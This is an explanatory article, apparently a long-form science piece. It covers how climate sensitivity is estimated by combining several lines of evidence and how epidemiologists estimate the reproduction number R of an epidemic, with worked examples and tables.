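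The correction assumes that warming in the eastern Pacific will catch up. However, climate models have generally failed to reproduce the observed pattern of warming in the Pacific and the Southern Ocean. If that pattern is a lasting response to carbon dioxide that the models lack, the assumption is wrong and sensitivity will be closer to the uncorrected figure. Sherwood and colleagues considered this unlikely, since natural swings in Pacific temperatures, volcanic eruptions and other temporary influences could explain much of the pattern.

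### Ice ages and warm periods

Past climates had thousands of years to adjust, so the ocean delay does not affect them. But it is hard to find out how warm they were and what caused the difference from today.

About 20,000 years ago, at the coldest point of the last ice age, the planet was around 5 °C colder than it was before industrialization. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice record how much carbon dioxide and methane the atmosphere contained. Large ice sheets reflected sunlight, there was less vegetation, and the air was dustier. These slow changes were partly responses to the cold, but Sherwood and colleagues counted them as forcings to isolate the effect of the faster feedbacks.

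| Difference from the pre-industrial climate | Forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Less carbon dioxide | −2.3 |
| Less methane and nitrous oxide | −0.9 |
| Larger ice sheets | −3.2 |
| Less vegetation | −1.1 |
| More dust | −1.0 |
| Total, before rounding | −8.4 |

During the ice age, a forcing of −8.4 W/m² caused 5 °C of cooling, so 4.0 W/m² would cause about 2.4 °C of warming. Feedbacks may have been weaker in the cold, and allowing for this raises the most likely figure to 2.5 °C. The result depends on how much colder the ice age was and on which changes are counted as forcings. If it was 7 °C colder, at the edge of the published estimates, the same calculation as the first gives 3.3 °C. Also treating vegetation and dust as feedbacks rather than forcings would raise that to 4.4 °C.

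The best-studied warm period is the middle of the Pliocene, just over three million years ago. The air contained roughly 375 parts per million of carbon dioxide and the planet was about 3 °C warmer than in preindustrial times, which gives a most likely sensitivity of 3.2 °C. The continuous ice-core record covers only the last 800,000 years, so researchers estimate Pliocene carbon dioxide from the chemistry of fossil shells. If the air actually contained much less carbon dioxide, the sensitivity could have been far higher. Errors in this estimate are largely unrelated to errors in the ice-age estimate, where the main doubts are about ice sheets and dust, so combining the two narrows the range more than either does alone. Sherwood and colleagues also examined a burst of warming about 56 million years ago, but left it out of their final calculation because they could only guess how feedbacks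 had differed in such a hot world.

### Emergent constraints

Climate models differ in their sensitivity and in things that people can measure today, and these differences are sometimes related. Climate scientists call such a relationship an emergent constraint. For example, models in which low clouds thin out more between cool and warm seasons tend to have higher sensitivities. A researcher can fit a line through the models' results, measure how much real clouds thin out between seasons, and read off the corresponding sensitivity.

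Sherwood and colleagues compared 17 emergent constraints, which are correlations across climate models between sensitivity and observable features of the climate, such as clouds, humidity, rainfall, temperature and winds. All gave a sensitivity between 2.8 and 4.2 °C, with an average of 3.6 °C. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because with only a few dozen models and a vast number of things to compare, some strong correlations will arise by chance. When researchers tested five constraints they had found in older models on a newer generation, four had no predictive value. The constraints also rely on many of the same models, which may share mistakes. Sherwood and colleagues left this evidence out of their main calculation, and adding it raised their result by only 0.1 °C.

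### Combining the evidence

Sherwood and colleagues calculated how well each possible sensitivity accounted for the process studies, the warming record and the past climates, then multiplied the three results. A sensitivity that fits two lines of evidence well but the third very badly therefore gets a low probability. If one line ruled out everything below 3 °C and another ruled out everything above 4 °C, the combined estimate would lie between 3 and 4 °C, even though neither line alone gave a narrow range.

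The combined median was 3.1 °C, with a central 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a central 90 per cent range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. They repeated the calculation without some of the evidence to see which evidence mattered most.

| Evidence used | Median (°C) | 90 per cent range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 3.1 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Without process studies | 3.1 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| Without the warming record | 2.9 | 2.0 to 4.6 |
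| Without past climates | 3.3 | 2.2 to 6.4 |

The warming record raises the lower end of the estimated range of climate sensitivity but does not lower the upper end. Evidence from past climates accounts for most of the reduction in the upper end, as RealClimate had suggested it might.

Multiplying the lines of evidence together is valid only if they are independent, because otherwise a shared mistake would count twice. Sherwood and colleagues looked for mistakes that could push two lines in the same direction and found one serious candidate. If models are wrong about the future pattern of warming, both the process studies and the corrected warming record will overstate sensitivity. Allowing for this slightly widened the 90 per cent range based on those two lines alone, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. Many other errors would partly cancel. For example, underestimating the cooling effect of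 aerosols in general would make sensitivity look too low in the modern record but too high in the dusty ice age.

The calculation also needs a prior, which is an assumption about how probable each value is before considering the evidence. Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation treated all strengths of each feedback as equally likely. This gives high sensitivities little weight, because they correspond to a narrow band of feedback strengths. Treating all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally likely instead raised the top of the 90 per cent range from 4.7 to 5.7 °C. The prior would hardly matter if the evidence were strong, so this shift shows that the evidence against high values is still limited. After this and other tests, they judged that the 66 per cent range could plausibly be as wide as 2.3 to 4.5 °C.

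With 1.2 °C of warming before feedback, the 90 per cent range for warming corresponds to an f of 0.61 ± 0.13. Roe and Baker also used 0.13, but as one standard deviation, which covers only about 68 per cent of the probability. Combining the evidence has therefore reduced the error in f by about 40 per cent, but the asymmetry that Roe and Baker described remains, with the range for warming extending twice as far above the median as below it. The IPCC reached a similar result in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

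### The dispute over higher sensitivity

James Hansen, a climate scientist at Columbia University, argues that the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C is much too low. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) state with more than 99 per cent confidence that sensitivity is substantially higher, and they attribute the IPCC's lower estimate to its reliance on global climate models. Hansen's group estimates about 4.5 °C. That value lies inside Sherwood and colleagues' 90 per cent range, so the disagreement is largely about confidence. The IPCC's estimate corresponds to an f of 0.60 and Hansen's to 0.73.

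One of the group's three arguments is an ice-age estimate of 4.8 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. Sherwood and colleagues estimate 2.5 °C from the same period. Based on the arithmetic above, assuming a colder ice age and including fewer forcings could account for most of the gap.

Another argument uses the warming since 1750, and its result depends on the estimate of aerosol forcing. The IPCC estimates that this forcing barely changed between 1970 and 2005, in which case a sensitivity of about 3 °C matches the rapid warming of those years. Hansen's group believes that aerosol cooling grew by about 0.5 W/m² over the period. The net forcing would then have been smaller, and it would take a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C to match the warming.

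The newest argument for high climate sensitivity is based on satellite data showing that Earth has become darker since 2000. In *Large Cloud Feedback Confirms High Climate Sensitivity*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) argue that the decline in reflected sunlight is too large to come mainly from anything except clouds. They attribute most of the decline to cloud feedback and some to cleaner air, because clouds form on aerosol particles and reflect less light when there are fewer particles. The split matters because cloud loss caused by cleaner air is a forcing, so it is not evidence of how strongly the climate responds to warming.

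The darkening has helped increase the energy imbalance, which grew by about 0.44 W/m² per decade between 2003 and 2024. Warming should counter such an increase by sending more heat to space. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* puts the current pace of warming at 0.27 °C per decade. If sensitivity is 3 °C, warming at that pace offsets 0.36 W/m² per decade, so the forcing must have grown by about 0.80 W/m² per decade. If sensitivity is 4.5 °C, forcing growth of 0.68 W/m² per decade is enough. These figures are rough because the warming and imbalance rates cover different periods, but the two forcing estimates differ by only 0.12 W/m² per decade. An error in the aerosol forcing could easily be that large, so the total imbalance alone is weak evidence for either sensitivity.

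Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, examined absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat separately. Both increased strongly between 2001 and 2023, and the models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce this. The finding is evidence against the low end of the sensitivity range, but it does not favor 4.5 °C over 3 °C, and it depends on the models having the right aerosol forcing.

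Other climate scientists have since disputed that models are missing anything so large. After correcting for energy that some models gain or lose through numerical errors, they found that the observed imbalance in every year, including the record year of 2023, lies within the range the models simulate. Natural variability could explain part, but not all, of the upward trend. A separate analysis found that the decline in low clouds is also within the models' range, and that it reflects both feedback and the direct effects of changing aerosols and greenhouse gases.

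Newer evidence that does not depend on the recent trend also points to a somewhat higher climate sensitivity. In 2026, Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi used the observed relationship between clouds and their surroundings, such as sea temperature, to estimate the feedbacks from high and low clouds separately. They put the probability that clouds reduce warming overall at less than 0.5 per cent, and their results imply a higher sensitivity than earlier cloud assessments did. This supports Hansen's case for a higher sensitivity, but the cloud feedback could be positive without being large enough to produce a sensitivity of 4.5 °C.

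## The reproduction number and the generation time of an epidemic

Climate feedbacks act at once, so nobody can count separate rounds of feedback. In an epidemic, each round is a new set of infected people. The reproduction number R is the average number of others each of them infects, and it has two versions.

The basic reproduction number, R₀, describes a population in which everyone is susceptible and nobody is taking precautions. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, treats it as the product of four things: how long people stay infectious, how often they meet others, how likely a meeting is to pass on the infection, and what share of the people they meet are susceptible. Someone who infects 0.4 people a day for five days infects two people. A disease that spreads slowly can therefore have a high R₀ if people stay infectious for years. R₀ is close to 1 for seasonal influenza,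 5 to 7 for smallpox and polio, and 12 to 18 for measles and whooping cough, although the values also depend on the population.

The effective reproduction number is the average number of people an infected person infects, given current immunity and precautions. If R₀ is 3 and 40 per cent of people are immune, an infected person infects 1.8 others on average. If everyone then halves their contacts, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

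### Strength and speed

R is the number of new cases per case, so it has no unit of time. Diekmann and two colleagues, who set out the modern definition in 1990, complained that people often wrongly call it a "rate". How fast an epidemic grows also depends on the generation time, defined here as the time from one person's infection to the infections that person causes. *Behind the Model*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses an average of 2.9 days for COVID-19 and 3.5 days for influenza.

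Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, give figures for a fast epidemic and a slow one. In the autumn of 1918, influenza cases in American cities typically grew by 0.20 a day, doubling every three and a half days. Hepatitis C grew by about 0.096 a year, doubling every seven years. Hepatitis C had the higher reproduction number, between 2.9 and 6.8 compared with less than 1.8 for influenza, but it spread more slowly because its generation time is around 20 years.

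R determines what share of infections a health authority has to prevent to stop an epidemic, and the growth rate determines how much time it has to do so. If R is 3, the authority has to prevent more than two-thirds of infections, whether cases double every three days or every three years.

### From the growth rate to R

Early in an outbreak, epidemiologists can usually measure the growth rate g from case counts, but they have to infer R. The formula for R depends on how much generation times vary from person to person.

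Suppose first that they don't vary, and that everyone who passes on the infection does so exactly T days after catching it. New cases then multiply by R every T days. Growth at a steady rate g multiplies them by e^(gT) over the same period, so

R = e^(gT).

If g is 0.1 a day, cases double about once a week. With a T of 5 days, R is e^0.5, or 1.65.

Now suppose that people become infectious immediately, infect others at a constant rate, and are equally likely to recover on any day, however long they have been ill. Generation times then follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common and a few are very long. If the average is T, infected people recover at a rate of 1/T a day and infect others at a rate of R/T a day. The number of infected people grows at the difference between these rates, so g = (R − 1)/T, which rearranges to

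R = 1 + gT.

The same g and T now give an R of 1.5.

R is lower in the second case because infections that happen early start their own chains sooner. This adds more growth than late infections take away, so a smaller R produces the same growth rate. In general, if an epidemic grows at rate g, the number of new infections t days ago was e^(−gt) times today's number. Today's number therefore equals itself times R times the average of e^(−gt) over all generation times, so R is one divided by that average. For example, if g is 0.1 per day and half of all generation times are 2 days and half are 8, the average of e^(−0.2) and e^(−0.8) is 0.634, which gives an R of 1.58.

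Wallinga and Lipsitch proved that a fixed generation time gives the highest possible R. They then applied several assumptions to the 1918 growth rate, using generation times that averaged 2.85 days in a study of Japanese households.

| Assumed generation times | R for influenza in 1918 |
|---|---|
| Exponential distribution | 1.57 |
| A latent stage, then an infectious stage | 1.65 |
| The times recorded in households | 1.73 |
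| All exactly 2.85 days | 1.77 |

The choice of formula made little difference here because cases grew only moderately within one generation. For hepatitis C, gT is 1.92, and the estimated reproduction number is 2.9 or 6.8 depending only on the formula.

A single formula can cover both simple cases and many in between. The mathematics magazine Plus gives R = (1 + gκT)^(1/κ) for generation times that follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that includes the exponential. Here κ is the variance of the generation time divided by the square of its average. The formula becomes 1 + gT when κ is 1 and approaches e^(gT) as κ approaches zero. The CDC figures for influenza imply a κ of 0.36. With growth of 0.1 a day, R would be 1.39, compared with 1.35 from 1 + gT and 1.42 from e^(gT).

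An error in the average generation time matters more. If g is 0.1 and the generation time is 10 days instead of 5, R is between 2 and 2.7. But an error in T cannot move the estimate of R from one side of one to the other. *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2009) proves that R₀ is above one exactly when the early growth rate is positive. Epidemiologists who know only that infections are truly increasing therefore know that R is above one, but they need the generation time to work out how far above.

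### Populations with several groups

One average can hide large differences. Children may infect more people than adults do, and mostly other children. Epidemiologists handle this with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many people in each group one infected person from each group infects. Take a made-up disease:

| | Infected by one adult | Infected by one child |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.6 | 0.8 |
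| Children | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If adults and children never met, the disease would die out in both groups, because an adult infects only 0.6 other adults and a child only 0.8 other children. Together they can sustain it. Starting with 100 infected adults, the next generations are:

| Generation | Adults | Children | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 90 | × 0.90 |
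| 2 | 60 | 42 | 102 | × 1.13 |
| 3 | 70 | 52 | 121 | × 1.19 |
| 4 | 83 | 62 | 145 | × 1.20 |

The first generation shrinks because it comes entirely from adults, who infect fewer people. After that, the mix settles at four adults for every three children, and each generation is 1.2 times the size of the last. With 40 adults and 30 children, for example, the next generation has 48 adults and 36 children. A mix that keeps its proportions is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which it grows is an eigenvalue. R is the largest, or dominant, eigenvalue. Other starting mixes converge on the same mix, so R determines whether the disease spreads.

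For two groups, the dominant eigenvalue is easy to calculate by hand. Take the average of the two within-group numbers, 0.7. Then add the square root of two terms: the square of half their difference, and the product of the two cross-group numbers. This gives

R = 0.7 + √(0.1² + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

The product 0.8 × 0.3 represents infections that pass from one group to the other and back. If either number were zero, infections could not return to the group they came from, and R would be 0.8, the larger of the two within-group numbers. Brouwer gives an example of this kind in which a person in one group infects 1.2 others on average, but 0.4 of those belong to a second group that never infects the first. R is 0.8, so the disease dies out even though people in the first group each infect more than one other person on average.

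At the opposite extreme, Diekmann and colleagues also analyse a sexually transmitted infection that passes only between men and women. Both within-group numbers are zero, so R is the square root of the product of the two between-group numbers. If an infected man infects 3 women on average and an infected woman infects 0.5 men, the product is 1.5 and R is 1.22. The number of new infections grows by half every two generations, because the infection takes two generations to pass from one sex to the other and back.

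### Chance extinction and superspreading

An outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above one, because R is an average and the first few patients may infect nobody. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the probability of this as 1/R₀ⁿ, where n is the number of people who start the outbreak. With an R₀ of 2, an outbreak dies out half the time if it starts with one case, but only 3 per cent of the time if it starts with five separate cases. With an R₀ of 1.2, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out 83 per cent of the time.

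That formula assumes a moderate amount of variation between people. For some diseases the variation is much larger, and a few superspreaders cause most of the infections. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* compared the numbers of imported and local cases in each country. The results suggested that about 10 per cent of infected people caused 80 per cent of the transmission. The study estimated k, a parameter that is smaller when fewer people cause most of the infections, at about 0.1.

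Unevenness makes extinction much more likely even if R₀ stays the same. With an R₀ of 2.5, the same kind of model gives these probabilities:

| Variation between people | Infect nobody | Outbreak from one case dies out |
|---|---|---|
| All equally infectious | 8% | 11% |
| Moderate (k = 1, the formula above) | 29% | 40% |
| Superspreading (k = 0.1) | 72% | 86% |

With superspreading, most introductions of a dangerous virus die out, and a country can escape a sustained outbreak several times in a row by luck. This becomes less likely as cases accumulate. Even with a k of 0.1, the chance that 20 separate cases all fail to start a sustained outbreak is only 5 per cent. Once there are that many cases, R₀ is a good guide to what happens next.

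Chance also affects outbreaks of diseases with an R₀ below one, which always die out but sometimes only after many cases. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* calls these outbreaks "stuttering chains" and gives monkeypox and Nipah virus as examples. With an R₀ of 0.9, the gain formula gives an average of 10 cases per chain.

A virus that starts below the threshold can also evolve past it. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated an animal virus that needs three adaptations to reach an R₀ of 2 in humans. In one scenario R₀ rises gradually, to 0.1, then 0.9, then 2. The stage at 0.9 produces large outbreaks that die out on their own, which gives health authorities some warning. In the other scenario R₀ stays at 0.1 until the last adaptation. In one such run, the virus jumped to humans 6,173 times before it took hold, and only 0.16 per cent of the earlier outbreaks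 had exceeded two cases. The record of human infections with H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia was compatible with both scenarios. A long series of failed outbreaks therefore suggests that the next introduction is unlikely to succeed, but it does not rule out that the virus could adapt.

### Why every epidemic ends

An epidemic that escapes chance extinction grows exponentially only while nearly everyone is still susceptible. As people recover and become immune, more of the contacts of an infected person are with people who cannot catch the disease. If people mix evenly and take no precautions, the effective reproduction number is R₀ multiplied by the share of the population still susceptible. It reaches one when that share has fallen to 1/R₀, so the share who must be immune is

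1 − 1/R₀.

The herd-immunity threshold is 50 per cent for an R₀ of 2 and between 92 and 94 per cent for measles. Brouwer warns that protection can be weaker than the threshold implies when people mix mainly with others like themselves, because a disease can still spread through a group with few immune members.

New infections begin to fall at the threshold, but they don't stop. Many people are infectious at that moment, and each infects slightly less than one other person on average, a number that keeps falling as the epidemic continues. The epidemic therefore overshoots, and its final size, the total share of people infected, is much larger than the threshold.

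*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* includes a short derivation of the final size. Let A be the share of the population who eventually catch the disease. Each of them passes on the infection R₀ times on average, counting exposures of people who have already had it, so the average person receives R₀A exposures. If exposures fall at random, the share of people who receive none is e^(−R₀A). Those are the people who escape infection, so

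A = 1 − e^(−R₀A).

Repeated substitution finds A, which cannot be isolated using elementary functions. For an R₀ of 2, putting A = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.865. Repeating the step with each new value gives 0.823, then 0.807, and eventually settles at 0.797. About 80 per cent of people catch the disease, although vaccinating 50 per cent beforehand would have prevented the epidemic.

| R₀ | Herd-immunity threshold | Final size |
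|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

An epidemic just above the threshold is therefore a runaway that ends after infecting a minority of people. The generation time does not appear in the equation, so two diseases with an R₀ of 2 would each infect 80 per cent of people, even if one epidemic took months and the other decades. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the equation in 1927 for a model with exponentially distributed infectious periods. Later work found that it holds for any distribution of infectious periods, as *Generality of the final size formula for an epidemic* (Ma and Earn, 2006) explains.

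People also change their behaviour as deaths rise. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) fitted several models to deaths from the first wave of COVID-19 in 19 US states and Washington, D.C. One model kept contact rates constant, and the others let transmission fall as deaths rose. Compared with one of these behavioural models, the constant-contact model gave a lower R₀ in all 20 places, typically by about 1.3, and a larger final size, typically by 3 percentage points. It also underestimated R₀ and overestimated final size on simulated epidemics whose true R₀ was known, so poor data cannot be the whole explanation. Only immunity can slow the epidemic in a model without behaviour change, so fitting that model to the observed slowdown produces too many infections.

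Caution can end a wave long before the population reaches the herd-immunity threshold, but it leaves more people susceptible. If people return to their old habits while the susceptible share is still above 1/R₀, the effective reproduction number rises above one again, and the remaining infections can start another wave.

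## How epidemiologists tell whether the reproduction number is above one

When people relax their precautions, a health authority needs to know quickly whether R has risen above one again. Formulas that convert a growth rate into R are of limited use here because they assume cases have been growing or shrinking at a steady rate. Epidemiologists instead compare each day's new cases with the earlier cases that could have caused them. For a disease that dies out each time it enters a country, they can ignore the dates and count how many cases each imported case leads to.

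### The renewal equation

Some of the people who catch an infection today catch it from someone infected yesterday, and others from someone infected last week. The renewal equation adds up these sources:

new infections today = R × (w₁ × infections yesterday + w₂ × infections two days ago + …).

Each weight w is the fraction of a person's onward infections that happen a given number of days after that person was infected. The weights describe the distribution of generation times, so they add up to one. The sum in brackets is the total infectiousness of the population today. Demographers use the same equation for births, with fertility at each age in place of infectiousness.

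*A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (Cori, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) estimates R by dividing today's new infections by the total infectiousness of people already infected. If people cause 20 per cent of their onward infections one day after catching a disease, 50 per cent after two days and 30 per cent after three, total infectiousness is 20 per cent of yesterday's new infections, plus 50 per cent of those from two days ago and 30 per cent of those from three days ago.

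| Day of infection | New infections | Weight | Infectiousness today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days ago | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Two days ago | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Yesterday | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Total | | | 29 |

If 35 people catch the disease today, R is 35/29, or 1.2. New infections have fallen since yesterday, but R is still above one because most of today's infections come from the smaller groups who caught the disease two and three days ago.

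This version of R is the number of people each infected person would infect if today's conditions continued. Cori and colleagues compare it to life expectancy, which demographers calculate from current death rates without waiting to see how long today's newborns live.

Daily counts are noisy, so the method usually assumes that R stays constant over a window of several days and pools the cases in it. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to show a change. For the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore, one-day windows gave estimates too erratic to show any trend, and four-week windows delayed the date on which R appeared to fall below one. With one-week windows, R fell below one about three days after the city introduced social distancing.

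Case counts can also be a poor guide to whether R is above one. In Hong Kong's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe lung infection, R fell below one soon after the peak, while new cases were still numerous. In a measles outbreak in Hagelloch, Germany, in 1861, R was still above one after cases had begun to fall, and a second peak followed. When a disease has a long generation time, the first estimate of R can take weeks. In Kosovo's smallpox outbreak of 1972, about 22 days separated a case from the cases it caused, and four weeks passed before there was enough data to estimate R.

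### Assigning cases to likely infectors

*Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Reveal Similar Impacts* (Wallinga and Teunis, 2004) used the same kind of weights to work out who probably infected whom. It considered pairs of cases because considering every possible network of infections is impractical. An outbreak of only 50 cases allows almost 7 × 10⁸² networks.

Suppose that A falls ill on day 1, B on day 2 and C on day 4, and that A brought the disease in. B must have caught it from A. C fell ill three days after A and two days after B. In the example above, a three-day gap has a weight of 0.3 and a two-day gap has a weight of 0.5, so the probability that A infected C is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5 per cent, and the probability that B did is 62.5 per cent. Adding up the probabilities that each person infected the others gives an R of 1.375 for A and 0.625 for B.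 If interviews establish that B infected C, the epidemiologist can set that probability to 100 per cent, as *Measles transmission during a large outbreak in California* describes.

C's R is zero, but perhaps only because the data stop on day 4. Without a correction, the method underestimates R for recent cases because the people they infect have not fallen ill yet. It is better suited to studying an outbreak afterwards.

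Wallinga and Teunis applied this method to four SARS outbreaks that all began with the same patient in early 2003. The World Health Organization issued a global alert on 12 March, around the time all four places introduced control measures.

| Average R | Hong Kong | Vietnam | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| After the alert | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

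A fall in R from 3 to 0.7 means that the measures prevented about 77 per cent of infections, if they caused the whole decline. The same reduction would be enough to stop a disease with an R of up to 4.3.

The outbreaks differed much more in size and duration than in R, and chance could explain this. When Wallinga and Teunis simulated 10,000 epidemics with the same underlying transmission, the average size was 685 cases, but the middle 95 per cent had between 27 and 2,446. A smaller outbreak is therefore weak evidence that one country controlled a disease better than another.

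### Errors in simulated epidemics

*Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) tested the estimators on simulated epidemics, because nobody knows the true R of a real one. In the simulations, R started at 2, dropped abruptly to 0.8 and later rose to 1.15, and the mean generation time was eight days.

Gostic and colleagues first tested each method on ideal data, with every infection recorded on the day it happened. Cori and colleagues' method followed R closely, even when R changed suddenly. The Wallinga–Teunis estimates changed about eight days before R did, because the number of infections a person causes depends on conditions over the following generation. A third method, which assumes exponentially distributed generation times, gave estimates that were too low when R was well above one. Gostic and colleagues recommend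 Cori and colleagues' method for following an epidemic as it happens.

They then deliberately assumed the wrong generation time. Assuming too long a time moved the estimates of R away from one, making a high R too high and a low R too low, while assuming too short a time moved them towards one. In both cases the error was small when R was close to one.

The example of 20, 30, 40 and 35 infections shows why. Suppose an epidemiologist wrongly assumes longer generation times, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for one, two and three days. The calculation gives more weight to the oldest and smallest group, so the total infectiousness falls from 29 to 25 and the estimate of R rises from 1.2 to 1.4. But if 30 people had caught the disease on each of the four days, the total infectiousness would be 30 and R would be one with either set of weights. When the number of infections is steady, the estimate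 doesn't depend on which earlier day today's infections came from. This helps because when R is near one, even a small error could make a growing epidemic look like a shrinking one.

An infection enters the statistics only after the person has developed symptoms, sought a test and received the result, so estimates of R from uncorrected data lag behind its true value by roughly the average delay. Deaths lag behind infections by two to three weeks.

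Some researchers corrected for this by subtracting a randomly chosen delay from the date of each case. But if 1,000 people catch a disease on the same day, differences in their delays spread the reports over many days, and subtracting random delays spreads the dates further. In the simulations this flattened the peaks and troughs, which can hide a change in R. Moving the whole curve back by the average delay worked better. Deconvolution, a statistical method that tries to reverse the spreading, worked best, but it requires accurate knowledge of how the delays vary. The most recent days also need a correction for cases not yet reported. Without it, an epidemic that is still growing can appear to be slowing down.

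Changes in case detection are more serious, because they can push the estimate across one. Missing most cases doesn't bias the estimate if the proportion missed stays constant, since new cases and total infectiousness are both reduced by the same factor. But suppose that 100 people catch a disease every day, so R is one, and better testing doubles the proportion detected from 10 to 20 per cent overnight. Reported cases jump from 10 to 20 a day. With the original weights, the estimate of R is 2 on the first day, 1.7 on the second and 1.2 on the third, before it returns to one. If the proportion detected instead grew by 5 per cent a day, the estimate would stay at about 1.1 while the improvement continued.

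The usual uncertainty ranges do not include this error, because they are calculated as if every infection were in the data. Gostic and colleagues warn that even the best methods will fail if testing changes and nobody accounts for it. Their main remedy is surveillance that tests a defined group of people under fixed rules, so that a rise in positive results is more likely to mean a rise in infections.

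### Imported cases and outbreak sizes

When R is below one, each imported case starts a chain of infections that ends by itself. The average chain has 1/(1 − R) cases, including the imported one, according to the gain formula. Epidemiologists can reverse the formula to estimate R from the share of cases that are imported.

Suppose a country records 100 cases, 40 of them in people who caught the disease abroad. The other 60 caught it from someone among the 100, so the average case caused 0.6 others. R is 0.6, or one minus the imported share. Each imported case led to an average of 100/40 = 2.5 cases, including its own, which equals 1/(1 − 0.6). The calculation doesn't require generation times, dates or information about who infected whom.

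Malaria case counts from Swaziland in Cauchemez (2015) show how misleading local cases can be on their own. The last column applies the formula to these counts, counting person-to-person transmission through mosquitoes.

| Year | Local cases | Imported cases | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 91 | 52 | 0.64 |
| 2011 | 207 | 170 | 0.55 |
| 2012 | 76 | 153 | 0.33 |

Local malaria cases more than doubled in 2011, but imported cases more than tripled, and each case led to fewer local infections than in the year before. The rise in local cases therefore doesn't necessarily mean that malaria control was failing.

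The method can never return a value above one, because it estimates R as the local share of all cases, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Suppose one traveller starts an outbreak with an R of 2. After three rounds of infection there have been 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 cases, 14 of them local, so the formula gives an R of 14/15, or 0.93. This is too low because the last eight people have not infected anyone yet. Dividing the 14 local infections by the seven people who have had time to infect others gives the correct answer of 2.

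The formula is therefore valid only if nearly all the chains have ended. An estimate of 0.93 might mean that transmission is just below the threshold, or that an epidemic is under way. To tell the two apart, an epidemiologist has to check whether cases are growing over time.

### Infections from animals

When a virus jumps from animals to people, the people infected by animals count as imported cases. World Health Organization surveillance in Zaire recorded 338 monkeypox cases between 1981 and 1986. Investigators attributed 245 to animals and 93 to contact with an infected person. This gives an R of 93/338, or 0.28, and an average chain of 1.4 cases.

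A single case in a remote village is easier to miss than a cluster, so such estimates tend to be too high. If the investigators had missed 100 people who caught the virus from animals and infected nobody, the true R would have been 0.21.

An R of 0.28 is far below one, but it applied only to the strain and population of the time. Smallpox vaccine also protects against monkeypox, and routine vaccination had ended by 1980, so immunity was declining. In 2022 a different strain spread from person to person in more than a hundred countries, mainly through sexual contact.

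### Measles after elimination

A country that has eliminated measles still has cases, because travellers keep bringing the virus in. *Epidemiology of transmissible diseases after elimination* (De Serres et al., 2000) defines elimination as a situation in which sustained transmission cannot occur and outbreaks from imported cases end naturally. This means R is below one. The paper proposes monitoring elimination through the share of cases that are imported and the distribution of outbreak sizes.

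In the United States, *Assessment of the status of measles elimination from reported outbreaks* used three methods for 1997 to 1999 and found an R between 0.6 and 0.7. Gastañaduy, Paul and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the Status of Measles Elimination in the United States, 2001–2014*, used four methods and found values from 0.45 to 0.72, the highest based on the share of cases that were imported. All of these estimates are below one, but the average chain they imply doubles from 1.8 cases at an R of 0.45 to 3.6 at 0.72.

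In *Maintenance of Measles Elimination Status in the United States for 20 Years*, Mathis, Clemmons and colleagues (2022) examined 3,873 cases from 2001 to 2019. The cases formed 872 clusters, counting single cases as clusters, so the average size was 4.4 and R was 0.78. They fitted the whole distribution of cluster sizes rather than only the average, which also showed how unevenly people transmitted the virus. The Wallinga–Teunis method gave 0.74. The estimate based on the share of cases that were imported is higher, at 0.81, because investigators identified only 747 importations and could not find the source of some outbreaks.

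Most of the clusters were single cases, but seven large outbreaks accounted for 48 per cent of all cases. Two related outbreaks that began in 2018 in Orthodox Jewish communities in New York accounted for 1,105 cases. Without those two, the average cluster size would imply an R of 0.69 instead of 0.78, so the national figure depends heavily on a few rare events.

It also doesn't show how transmission changed in those communities, where vaccination rates were low. R was as high as 6.2 in the first week of the New York outbreaks and averaged 2.0 over the next two weeks. It then fluctuated around one for ten months until transmission ended. Mathis and colleagues warn that a country can lose its elimination status when control measures prevent rapid growth but don't stop transmission.

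Choosing an outbreak to study because it is large can also bias the estimate of R upward. In December 2014, 40 Californians caught measles at Disneyland, and 91 more cases followed in the state. If only one patient is counted as a starting case, the formula gives an R of 130/131, or 0.99. But this includes the burst of infections that drew attention to the outbreak. Blumberg, Worden and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak*, therefore treated all 40 Disneyland cases as starting cases, which gave an R of 91/131, or 0.69, with a 95 per cent range of 0.48 to 1.04.

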